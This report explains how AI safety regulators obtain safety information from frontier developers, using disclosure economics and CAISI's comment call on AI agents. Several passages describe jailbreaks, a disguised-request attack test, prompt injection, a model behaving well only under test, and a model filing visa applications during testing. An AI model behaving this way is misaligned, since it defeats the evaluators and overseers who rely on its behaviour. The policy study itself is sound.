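# How regulators obtain technical safety information from AI developers

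## What safety regulators need to know and why developers know it first

Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up an office to examine the most capable AI models for dangers such as help with weapons, attacks on computer networks and behaviour that escapes human control. In this report, "AI safety body" means any such office, with or without legal powers. A handful of companies, the frontier AI developers, make these models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An AI safety body learns most of what it knows about a model's dangers from the company that trained the model.

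These offices need technical safety information, meaning facts about what a model can do, how it misbehaves, how the company secures it and uses it internally, and what has already gone wrong. Forecasts of job losses and companies' opinions on what the law should be fall outside that definition, though companies often send both to the same officials. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. The table uses narrower categories, based on what a regulator would do with each item.

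| Kind of information | Who has it first | What a regulator would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as how far a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | The developer, and any outside tester it has let in | Decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, or a delay, before release |
| Safeguards: training to refuse, filters, monitoring, and the record of attempts to break them | The developer | Try to break them, and press for repairs |
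| Security: who can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company guards them | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Judge the risk of theft or sabotage |
| Use inside the company: which tasks the model does, how long it runs alone, who checks its work | The developer | Find risks that begin before release |
| Incidents and near misses | The developer, sometimes the victim | Warn others and look for a pattern across companies |
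| Computing power for training and running models | The developer and its cloud provider | Work out which models a law covers, and see a large new one coming |

Unlike the other entries, computing power measures size and gives little indication of danger. It is attractive because a figure is available before any testing. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, set its initial reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had also suggested computing power as a first filter, but conceded that better data and new algorithms can let a smaller model perform as well.

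Information about how developers use their own models internally is newer to the list. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) turns it into questions a regulator could send to a company. They include whether a model typically works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what share of the changes to the next model's training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's computing goes to models used internally. A sudden rise in the computing used internally could mean that the company is handing more of its own research to AI.

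A regulator's powers determine how much of this information it can use. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills models AI supervision on bank supervision. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and examine new products before they reach the market. An AI supervisor with the same access could begin by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If it found a serious problem, it could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills acknowledges that a regulator holding so many secrets would itself become a target for hackers.

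### Why the gap is wide in AI

An information asymmetry exists when one side knows facts that the other side needs to make decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: the data used to train a model, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. For example, filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, but outsiders who don't know what the data contained cannot judge how well the filtering worked.

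Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants face the same problem and have had decades to develop ways around it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must file trial protocols and results before and during testing. Some of the information gap in AI therefore comes from the law, and legislators could narrow it. The rest comes from the technology and how companies develop it.

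Regulators need access to an AI model to test it. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares this testing to car crash tests, in which the US road safety agency can learn a good deal about a car by driving it into a wall. But an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers, and nobody else can run it without permission. Even after release, outsiders usually reach it through an interface with filters, which can hide what the model is able to do without them.

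A government can at least write its own tests. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company Scale AI worked with the US government's testing centre on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the data private because models learn the content of widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. Of the roughly 30 models it tested, the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it most of the time. These results cover the capabilities and safeguards rows of the table, but a government can run such a test only on models it can access.

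AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, are hard to evaluate from their results alone. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a test checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, the evaluator has to see every step the agent took. When a developer uses an agent internally, the records of those steps belong to the developer.

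Developers also release new models every few months, and versions for internal use can change faster still. According to Kwon and Casper, this is because outside customers want a stable product, while a company's own engineers can keep retraining a model and connecting it to other systems. A test result describes one version on one date. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report standard scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. That would help, though a model can still change a lot between reports.

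The gap is widest for models that a company uses before outsiders know they exist. After a public release, a regulator can follow user complaints, researchers' studies, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals without the company's help. Internal use produces none of these. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its model Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The company also reported that a preview version had made its staff four times as productive on average. Outsiders know both facts because Anthropic chose to publish them. Kwon and Casper describe the regulator's position as circular, because it needs information to decide where to direct its oversight but could compel that information only through oversight. The laws of 2025 also leave gaps in their coverage of internal models.

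Developers do not always have this information themselves. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, even by the developer. A regulator with full access to a company's records would still not learn about capabilities the company had never thought to test for.

### Who can compel and who can only ask

CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and can request information from developers but cannot require it. It began as the AI Safety Institute and in 2026 took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the earlier abbreviation is still more familiar.

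The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, tests models by agreement with developers. It too can only ask.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, the Office can compel developers to provide documents and can evaluate their models. The Act also provides for fines.

California's authorities can also compel developers to disclose information, but only the items on a fixed list. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to send safety reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue those that do not comply. Kwon and Casper note that these reports summarize risks without including the underlying test data.

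The US government has chosen to ask developers for safety information rather than require it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order also states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in November that would make such reviews compulsory. CAISI's own legal status was still unsettled in the summer of 2026, when a House committee had only just advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents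 during training and testing, and the recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created in October 2026, declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents, after Anthropic reported that a model under test had filed visa applications on a government website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported the declaration. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the statement called this a national security obligation and named no penalty or means of enforcement. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may well comply, but it is unknown whether one that refused would face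 consequences.

### A scheme for responsible reporting

Two years before these arrangements, Kolt and colleagues described how a fuller system might operate. Some of them were researchers at Google DeepMind, so the scheme partly reflects a developer's view of what developers could accept.

A participating company would document all three kinds of information and send all of it to government. It would also share material on risks, harms and mitigations with other developers and with independent experts in universities and civil society. Details of development, such as a model's architecture and training data, would go only to government. Rivals could thus learn what a model did in a dangerous incident without learning how the company built it. The experts would also advise officials on what information to request.

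Only developers that contribute information would receive any. This rule gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding. It probably works best on companies with something to learn. A developer that believes its safety team is the best in the industry gains less from the exchange, and may well have the information the others want most.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to reporting. Developers fear exposing trade secrets, damaging their reputations and being sued. They may also hold back until competitors commit themselves. Reports can be wrong, by accident or on purpose, and officials may lack the skill to understand them or the security to protect them. For a voluntary system, the remedies include sharing reports with other developers anonymously, though this fails if the tests reveal who ran them. Each company could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages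 as it takes part in good faith. With legislation, a government could protect companies from liability for what they report and punish false reporting. The scheme does not settle whether companies should report at fixed dates or once a model crosses some threshold of risk. The line between families of information is also unclear, since a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safety measure and a commercial secret.

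A company that must hand over the results of its safety tests may run fewer of them, even if the regulator promises to keep the results confidential.

### Gladly shared, kept back, never looked for

That possibility suggests sorting safety information by whether the developer knows it and would want to share it, as well as by subject. This reference uses three categories of its own: results a developer would gladly share, results it would rather keep back, and problems nobody has yet looked for.

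In a hypothetical example, a developer called Larkfield has a test called Harbour, whose 200 tasks each ask a model to break into a simulated company network. With every safeguard on, Larkfield's new model refuses 194 of the tasks. Larkfield would gladly share that result, and will probably include it when it announces the model.

Its staff then try again, disguising the same requests as routine maintenance, and the model completes 70 of the 200. Larkfield would rather not disclose this result. It has selfish reasons, since the figure could delay the release and please its competitors, but it also has a legitimate concern that a public account of the disguise would teach attackers how to use it. Charnock and colleagues accept that concern and propose two levels of disclosure, with a summary for the public and the details for regulators and trusted outsiders.

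Harbour runs one copy of the model for one hour, but customers will run dozens of copies together for days. Nobody at Larkfield has tried that, so there is no result to share or withhold.

A regulator can learn about the 194 refusals by asking, although the number means little unless the regulator also knows what else Larkfield tried. To learn about the 70 break-ins, it needs a legal demand, a confidential channel that Larkfield trusts, or enough access to repeat the test. Neither goodwill nor a legal demand will reveal the dozens of copies, because no record of them exists until someone thinks of the experiment and runs it.

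Outsiders do find such things when developers give them access. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government bodies AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found weaknesses including "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. Both cases, described in Charnock and colleagues' paper, depended on the company's consent. They show that outside testers can find what a company's own staff missed, but not how often companies refuse access.

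Problems can also move from one group to another. Suppose a new law obliges Larkfield to report every Harbour result. The easiest way to avoid reporting 70 break-ins would be never to try the maintenance disguise. A result that Larkfield would have kept back would then become a problem nobody has looked for. The regulator would know no more than before, and Larkfield would know less. A law could prevent this by requiring the disguised round by name, but only for tests that somebody has already thought of.

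Technical safety information reaches governments from developers through six channels, and the value of each depends on when a regulator can trust what a developer reports. In a public call for comment, an agency invites written views from anyone, and both developers and their critics respond. An advisory panel of outside experts counsels the agency but does not make its decisions. Companies and interest groups also make their case in meetings with officials, often in private. Reporting duties require a developer to file set documents, and a formal information request goes further: it is a letter that uses a law to demand particular documents or answers from a named company. Incident reports can reveal problems nobody had looked for, but only after something has gone wrong. Government testing and outside audits, including pre-release testing, let people who do not work for the developer look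 for those problems beforehand.

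## When a regulator can trust what a developer reports

Economists have long studied advice from people with something to gain. In their models, a sender knows a fact that a receiver needs to make a decision, and the two disagree about what the receiver should do. Here the sender is an AI developer and the receiver is a regulator. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this research into models where the sender can lie and models where the receiver can check any statement, so the sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

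### Claims the regulator cannot check

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the Harbour test, tells a regulator that its new model is safe but offers no data. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a claim can still be informative, and more so when the two sides want similar things.

Suppose the model's safety is a number from 0 to 1. Before Larkfield reports, the regulator thinks every value is equally likely. After the report, the regulator chooses how loose the rules should be, also from 0 to 1, and wants the looseness to match the safety. Larkfield knows the true safety value and wants the looseness to exceed it by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual looseness and the looseness it wanted.

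If *b* = 0.1 and the regulator believed exact figures, Larkfield would add 0.1 to each one. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, Larkfield would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. The regulator can still trust a vaguer statement. For example, Larkfield could say "risky" when safety is below some cutoff *x* and "safe" when it is above. The regulator's best choice is then the middle of the reported range, which is *x*/2 after "risky" and (1 + *x*)/2 after "safe".

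The cutoff holds only if a developer whose model sits exactly at *x* is indifferent between the two words. That developer wants rules of *x* + *b*, so this point must lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = ¼ + *x*/2

Solving for *x* gives a cutoff of 1/2 − 2*b*, or 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. The regulator then sets the rules at 0.15 if the developer calls its model risky, or at a looser 0.65 if the developer calls it safe. A developer whose model scores 0.2 wants rules of 0.3, so it admits that the model is risky because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

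Larkfield cannot credibly be more precise than this. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Dean, 2017), derives the general case. With the bias on the developer's side, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. For Larkfield, *b* is 0.1, so three ranges would have lengths *L*, *L* + 0.4 and *L* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *L* is zero. In general, a developer can credibly send three different messages only if *b* is below 1/12, and two only if *b* is below 1/4. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to 0, the developer calls every model safe, and the regulator learns nothing.

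Without any message, the regulator's average squared error is the variance of the whole scale, 1/12 or 0.083. The variance within a range of length *L* is *L*²/12, and the model falls in that range with probability *L*. With two possible messages, the average squared error therefore falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, so a one-word report from a biased developer removes nearly two thirds of the regulator's uncertainty.

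The vagueness also hurts Larkfield. Its average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if Larkfield could tell the exact truth and the regulator believed it. A developer can therefore have selfish reasons to want a regulator that can check its claims.

Even two credible messages are not guaranteed. Dean notes that the model always has another outcome, in which the sender chooses its words at random, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing only its own behavior.

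Governments cannot check much of what developers have told them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023 and later at the Seoul summit. It finds that outsiders learn only what the companies choose to disclose, and that no forum exists where a company must justify its safety decisions.

The model assumes that Larkfield dislikes rules that are much too loose. That is reasonable for a company that fears being blamed for a disaster, but a company that wants the loosest rules it can get would always say "safe". The model also assumes that the regulator knows *b*, which nobody can measure for a real developer. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises work by Morgan and Stocken on a receiver who is unsure of the sender's bias. In that work, a sender who shares the receiver's aims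 can reveal the truth exactly, but only when the news is bad enough. A regulator therefore has more reason to believe an admission, such as Anthropic's about the visa applications, than a reassurance.

Developers meet the same officials repeatedly, unlike the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, who speaks only once, and this should make their reports easier to trust. In a model by Olszewski, which Blume and colleagues also describe, a sender who cares enough about looking honest reveals everything. But a false report damages a developer's reputation only if the truth eventually comes out, which may not happen when an AI model never leaves the company.

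Because safety has more than one dimension, a regulator can also ask a developer to compare risks. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) find that even experts with strong biases can make credible comparisons. Suppose Larkfield equally wants loose rules on cyberattacks and on biological weapons. Naming cyberattacks as the bigger worry makes the biological risk look smaller, so any loosening of the biological rules is offset by tighter rules on cyberattacks, and the company has little reason to lie about which risk is greater. A regulator that cannot check Larkfield's answers may learn more by asking for its worst result than by asking whether the model is safe.

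*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) finds that a developer can be less candid when the regulator has its own test results. A likely reason is that a regulator with its own evidence gives the developer's word less weight, so an exaggeration is less likely to push the rules further than the developer wants. The regulator's own tests may still be well worth having, but it cannot count on them to make the developer more candid.

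### Results the regulator can check

Now suppose Larkfield can prove its test results, for example by handing over complete logs or giving officials enough access to repeat the test. It can withhold a result but cannot fake one. Suppose also that it wants the loosest rules possible, whatever the truth. In the previous model, that preference would have ended all communication.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a receiver in this position should treat silence as bad news. Suppose the regulator assumed that silent developers were average, at 0.5. Every developer with a result above 0.5 would then publish it, and those still silent would average 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by publishing, which would lower the average among those still silent to 0.125. This would continue until only a developer with the worst possible result had no reason to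 publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

Real markets seldom unravel completely. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which studies disclosure about AI systems, gives the example of food labels, where makers of unhealthy products often leave out facts that makers of healthy ones volunteer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that company managers can keep quiet about news that would move the share price because outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

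Imagine 100 developers like Larkfield, of which 80 have run a test and 20 have not. The results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and developers with a result below some threshold *t* stay silent. The silent group then contains the 20 untested developers, whose average safety is 0.5, and 80*t* developers with bad results, whose average is *t*/2. The regulator cannot separate them, so it treats every silent developer as having the average safety of the whole group. A developer whose result is exactly *t* must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so *t* must equal that average:

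*t* = (20 × 0.5 + 80*t* × *t*/2) / (20 + 80*t*)

Multiplying out gives 4*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.31. In general, if a share *q* of developers has not tested, *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). If half have not tested, the threshold rises to 0.41.

| Developers that have tested, out of 100 | Results that stay hidden | Tested and silent | Not tested | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 0.41 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
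| 80 | below 0.31 | 25 | 20 | 55 |
| 99 | below 0.09 | 9 | 1 | 90 |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising. A single untested developer gives nine others somewhere to hide.

Dye's assumption fits AI well. Kwon and Casper describe how a regulator may not know that an internal model exists, in which case it cannot know which tests the developer has run on it. Unlike Dye's managers, real developers can also run many tests and choose which results to publish. If Larkfield ran ten versions of a test, with scores spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and published only the best, its published score would be genuine but would average 0.91. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* makes the same point about model cards, the fact sheets that companies issue with their models. A regulator therefore needs to know how many tests a developer ran as well as the published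 results.

A developer may also have an innocent reason to stay silent. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, considers information that costs a firm money to reveal. Larkfield, for example, might withhold a good result because the test logs would help a competitor copy its methods. That reason is much weaker when the developer can report confidentially. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can give commercially sensitive material to government at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

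*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for safety studies. At one level, researchers share model weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who can repeat the work. At another, they withhold the material for now, but register that it exists and explain why they are withholding it. A registered result is still secret, but the regulator knows that someone ran the test, which it does not know in Dye's model.

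Unravelling also needs an audience that is suspicious of silence. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that an AI company can often win more users by appearing trustworthy than by making its claims easy to verify. Regulators therefore cannot rely on customers to make companies disclose bad results. A regulator is better placed to be suspicious, but its suspicion achieves little unless it can act on it. CAISI, for example, has no rules to tighten when a developer stays silent.

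### A duty to test as well as a duty to disclose

The obvious remedy, a law requiring developers to disclose every result they have, can discourage testing. If every developer complies, one that reports nothing has not tested, so the regulator treats it as average, at 0.5. A developer that tests can also expect 0.5 on average, but it has to pay for the test. It therefore gains nothing by testing, and it has good reason not to test if its engineers suspect a bad result.

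Without the law, developers gained from testing unless it was very expensive. When 80 of the 100 developers had tested, a silent one was treated as a 0.31. A developer that had tested could publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and so averaged 0.55. A duty to disclose, on its own, removes that gain, which is why there is a worry that companies will run fewer tests if they must hand over the results.

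A duty to test also solves the problem. If the regulator knows that every developer has run a given test, no developer can hide a result by pretending it never ran the test, and unravelling can begin again. In theory, developers would then publish without any duty to disclose, but in practice a regulator needs both duties, because if it cannot punish silence it needs a legal right to the result. A registry of planned tests would also help, for the same reason that drug regulators want a trial protocol before the trial starts.

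Claims that a regulator cannot check raise a similar problem. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender has to spend resources to learn the facts. She passes on everything she learns, but she studies the question less than she would if the receiver shared her aims, because facts she could not credibly report are not worth the resources. A regulator can therefore get completely frank answers from a developer that has not studied the question very hard.

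Companies may disobey these duties even when they are written into law. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms under a legal duty still weigh the cost of complying against the damages they would pay if caught. What a regulator may demand depends on how it words the demand. The California report notes that American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and supplying it is not too burdensome. A demand for the scores on a named test would probably meet that standard more easily than a demand for the company's view of its overall risk, and of the two answers, the regulator can check only the scores.

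### Informants with opposed interests

A regulator can also listen to people whose aims oppose the developer's. Suppose a campaign group that favours strict rules has seen the same test results as Larkfield. The group wants to publish any result that Larkfield would hide, so the regulator eventually learns all the results, even though neither side cares about informing it.

In practice the group will have seen only some of the results. If it obtains each bad result with a probability of one half, then among the 100 developers in the earlier example, 80 of which have tested, the number whose bad results stay hidden falls from about 25 to 15. The drop is less than half because the regulator reasons that the group would probably have exposed a very bad result, and so treats silent developers a little better. Developers respond by hiding any result below 0.37 instead of 0.31.

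Rivalry can make claims more reliable even when nobody can prove them. Suppose a regulator separately asks the developer Larkfield and its cloud provider how much computing power went into training a model, and inspects both if their answers differ. Each then has a reason to tell the truth as long as it expects the other to do so. This works only if both know the answer and have not agreed on a story beforehand. Such collusion is harder to rule out if the cloud provider has invested in Larkfield.

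Adding informants can leave a regulator better or worse informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that the result depends on whether it is revealing evidence or concealing it that takes effort or carries risk. Each informant expects the others' evidence to move the regulator toward that informant's own view, so it gains less from either revealing or hiding a fact. If hiding or falsifying evidence is difficult or risky, informants do less of it and the regulator learns more. If revealing evidence is difficult or risky, they leave the job to each other, and the regulator can end up knowing less than it would with fewer informants. A government that invites more people to contribute should therefore make evidence easy to submit. Penalties for false answers also help by making concealment riskier.

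In AI, few parties are both willing and able to challenge what a developer reports. Developers compete for customers, but most of them would save money under looser rules, so a rival that knows about Larkfield's weakness may keep quiet in case officials ask about its own. The groups that want strict rules seldom see internal results. Employees do, and SB 53 requires large developers in California to set up anonymous internal channels for staff concerns, with monthly updates on how the company is investigating. Those channels lead to the company, so concerns raised through them do not automatically reach a regulator.

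*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes a game that includes a regulator, a developer, a user and, in the role of opponent, commentators who investigate developers' claims. Journalists and academics do investigate such claims, but mostly after a release.

### Too much true information

In all these models the regulator has unlimited time to read. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a party can control a regulation when the regulator lacks that time, through the volume and complexity of what the party submits. Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls this "information capture", and it can happen even if everything submitted is true.

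American administrative law obliges an agency to consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule. Comments can be any length, and those who submit them pay none of the cost of reading them. Companies with large legal and technical staffs therefore send whatever might help them. The growing file makes the rulemaking more expensive for everyone else to follow. Public interest groups also find it harder to explain to donors why a dispute over some technical detail matters, so they lose support as their costs rise. Some drop out halfway through, leaving officials with submissions only from the companies, which also threaten to sue.

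Suppose Larkfield files 6,000 pages on how a regulator should test for cyberattack risk. A charity has two analysts who can each read 50 pages a day, so they need 60 working days to read the file once, but the agency accepts replies for only 30. If the weak point in Larkfield's argument is in the half they haven't read, the regulator won't hear about it from them. Disclosure and rivalry both fail here because nobody has time to read the whole file, even though Larkfield has hidden nothing and the charity wants to expose the weakness.

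Wagner's version of capture works even on honest officials who are trying to resist it, whereas older theories relied on officials who could be swayed by campaign contributions or the promise of a job. It can also happen without any plan, since each company may only be trying to leave nothing out. But some companies do plan it, and as early as 1978, Owen and Braeutigam advised firms on using large technical filings to gain influence over an agency.

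Wagner traces the problem to "filter failure", a phrase from the writer Clay Shirky. Other parts of the law make speakers select what matters. Appeal courts limit the length of written arguments, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time, but agencies have no equivalent rules. Her proposals include more deference from the courts when a balanced range of groups has taken part, and letting agency experts draft rules before interested parties get involved. She would also set large companies against each other. A competitor with its own engineers could read Larkfield's 6,000 pages, as long as it stood to gain from finding the mistake.

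Steven Croley, another legal scholar, doubts that information capture is common. He argues that when a group gives an agency biased information, its opponents will usually be ready to correct it, and he found little or no evidence for the theory. Wagner replies that the cost of taking part drives those opponents away. Part of her evidence is that major newspapers mentioned only about 15% of 90 federal standards on toxic air pollution over twenty years. That makes her account plausible, but industry does not necessarily get its way on a rule that few people notice. Studies of which comments agencies cite and act on offer a more direct test.

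AI meets some of the conditions for information capture. The subject is technical, and a handful of companies employ many of the people who understand it. But AI is in the news far more than toxic air standards were, which makes it easier for critics to raise money and stay involved. The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker against a body like CAISI, whose guidance is voluntary, than against an agency that writes binding rules. Information capture in AI is therefore most likely in details such as how to run a test or what counts as a reportable incident, where few journalists will follow the argument. Language models can now summarise a long submission in minutes, which would have helped Larkfield's critics, but they also make long submissions easier to write.

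### When the developer does not know either

When these models are applied to AI, their most doubtful assumption is that the sender knows the truth. Unlike a food company, which knows what is in its food, a developer can only estimate how its AI system will behave.

Unreliable tests can make a developer's uncheckable claims much less informative, even if its bias stays the same. Suppose Larkfield still has a bias of 0.1, but its tests reveal the model's true safety only half the time. The other half they give a random number, and Larkfield cannot tell which has happened. It should then move its estimate halfway from the test result towards 0.5. Its estimates now cover a range half as wide, so the same bias matters twice as much, as though *b* were 0.2. Larkfield will say "risky" only when its test result is below 0.1. Its message reduces the regulator's average error from 0.083 to only 0.078,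 compared with 0.031 when Larkfield knew the truth. If the tests worked 40% of the time or less, no message would be credible.

Even a genuine, checkable result can mislead everyone who sees it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats a safety test as a game between an evaluator and an AI model that may have aims of its own. If the evaluator deploys the model, the model scores 1 for taking the action it prefers, and the evaluator gains or loses a point depending on what the model does. If the evaluator does not deploy it, both score 0. A misaligned model, whose aims conflict with the evaluator's, does best by behaving well in the test and then doing as it likes after release. It can do this only if it can tell testing from deployment, so a good test has to look just like real use.

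In this case the developer, like the regulator, relies on a source that may be misleading it. If so, a developer required to test its model and disclose the result would report a falsely reassuring one, and a rival informant who relied on the same test would confirm it. A regulator can guard against this only by having someone with enough access to the model design and run a different test.

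## Public comment periods

A US agency usually has to consult the public before it issues a binding rule, through a procedure called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a draft, invites anyone to comment in writing, and considers the comments before it issues a final version. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments. The agency publishes an explanation with the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency did not address a serious objection. Political scientists have described the procedure as a way for elected officials to monitor agencies.

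In a public call for comment, an agency asks for views without proposing a rule. The agency doesn't have to answer the comments, and commenters normally have nothing to challenge in court. Some agencies use these calls to collect facts before they decide what to do. CAISI uses them because it has no power to write binding rules for developers.

### CAISI's call on AI agents

CAISI opened such a call on 8 January 2026 to learn how to keep AI agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives it tools to act on the outside world. Anyone could reply, though CAISI particularly wanted to hear from computer security researchers and from companies that build or deploy agents. Commenters had 60 days, until 9 March, to submit through regulations.gov.

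CAISI asked 24 questions about threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, limits on where an agent can act, and priorities for government and research. It marked nine of them for respondents with limited time. Some of the threats come from attackers, who can plant a backdoor in a model or hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read (indirect prompt injection). CAISI also asked about agents that do damage without any tampering, because they pursue the wrong objective. In two questions, it asked how threats and defences differ between internal and external use of an agent.

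NIST would post every relevant comment "without change or redaction", which limited what developers could safely say. It therefore told commenters to leave out confidential business information. A developer that submitted a damaging test result would also reveal it to customers, competitors and potential attackers. CAISI evidently knew that disclosure could help attackers, since it asked which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities.

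*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments. The docket numbers on the filings it lists run as high as 532, so the total number of comments was probably several times larger. Commenters included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as security companies, banks, about a dozen trade associations, several university groups and California's privacy regulator.

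Most commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of writing a new one. Several argued that nobody should rely on a model to refuse hidden instructions, and that software outside the model should block forbidden actions. Two policy groups cited attacks that got past defences against such instructions more than 90% of the time. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure would need agents that work at least 99.9% of the time. These comments are useful for writing guidance, but very little in them describes a danger in a particular company's model.

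Commenters often gave advice that suited their own businesses. Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, wanted each agent to have a digital identity. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. Both ideas may be good. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could capture the process, because the commenters came from so many parts of the industry. They worry more that once NIST chooses a design, every other company must build to fit it. Even a voluntary standard can become the test of reasonable care in a lawsuit, or a condition for winning a government contract or buying insurance, so a company can have as much reason to influence it as a binding rule.

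The frontier developers were selective about which questions they answered. By Wallsten and Oh Lam's classification, OpenAI addressed all nine priority questions, including two on how to assess an agent's security. Google concentrated on threats and security practices. Anthropic (2026) called CAISI's questions urgent but addressed none of those on assessment. Respondents did not have to answer every question, so these omissions may mean little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, did address assessment in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). It recommended that CAISI develop rigorous ways to evaluate agents and that NIST consider enabling attacks on agents in highly realistic settings. The response advises the government on how to test agents but does not include the companies' own test results.

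### What came of the call

NIST said in its announcement of the call that the comments would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own research. The first product was a summary in May 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that these threats discourage people from adopting them. Commenters also agreed that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards. Peter Cihon, one of the summary's five authors, was also the contact named in the original call.

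The comments' effect on later policy is harder to trace. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In October, NIST and two security agencies published their ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, with a new definition that covers this case. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas in the new kind the AI system is the source. The definition applies when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. It excludes harm caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions.

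The two companies may have helped bring that about, but the timing is weak evidence that they did. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST described the practices as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, six months before the call opened. The agencies also drew on established frameworks and CAISI's experience testing models, and a task group in a NIST consortium gave feedback. NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents in May.

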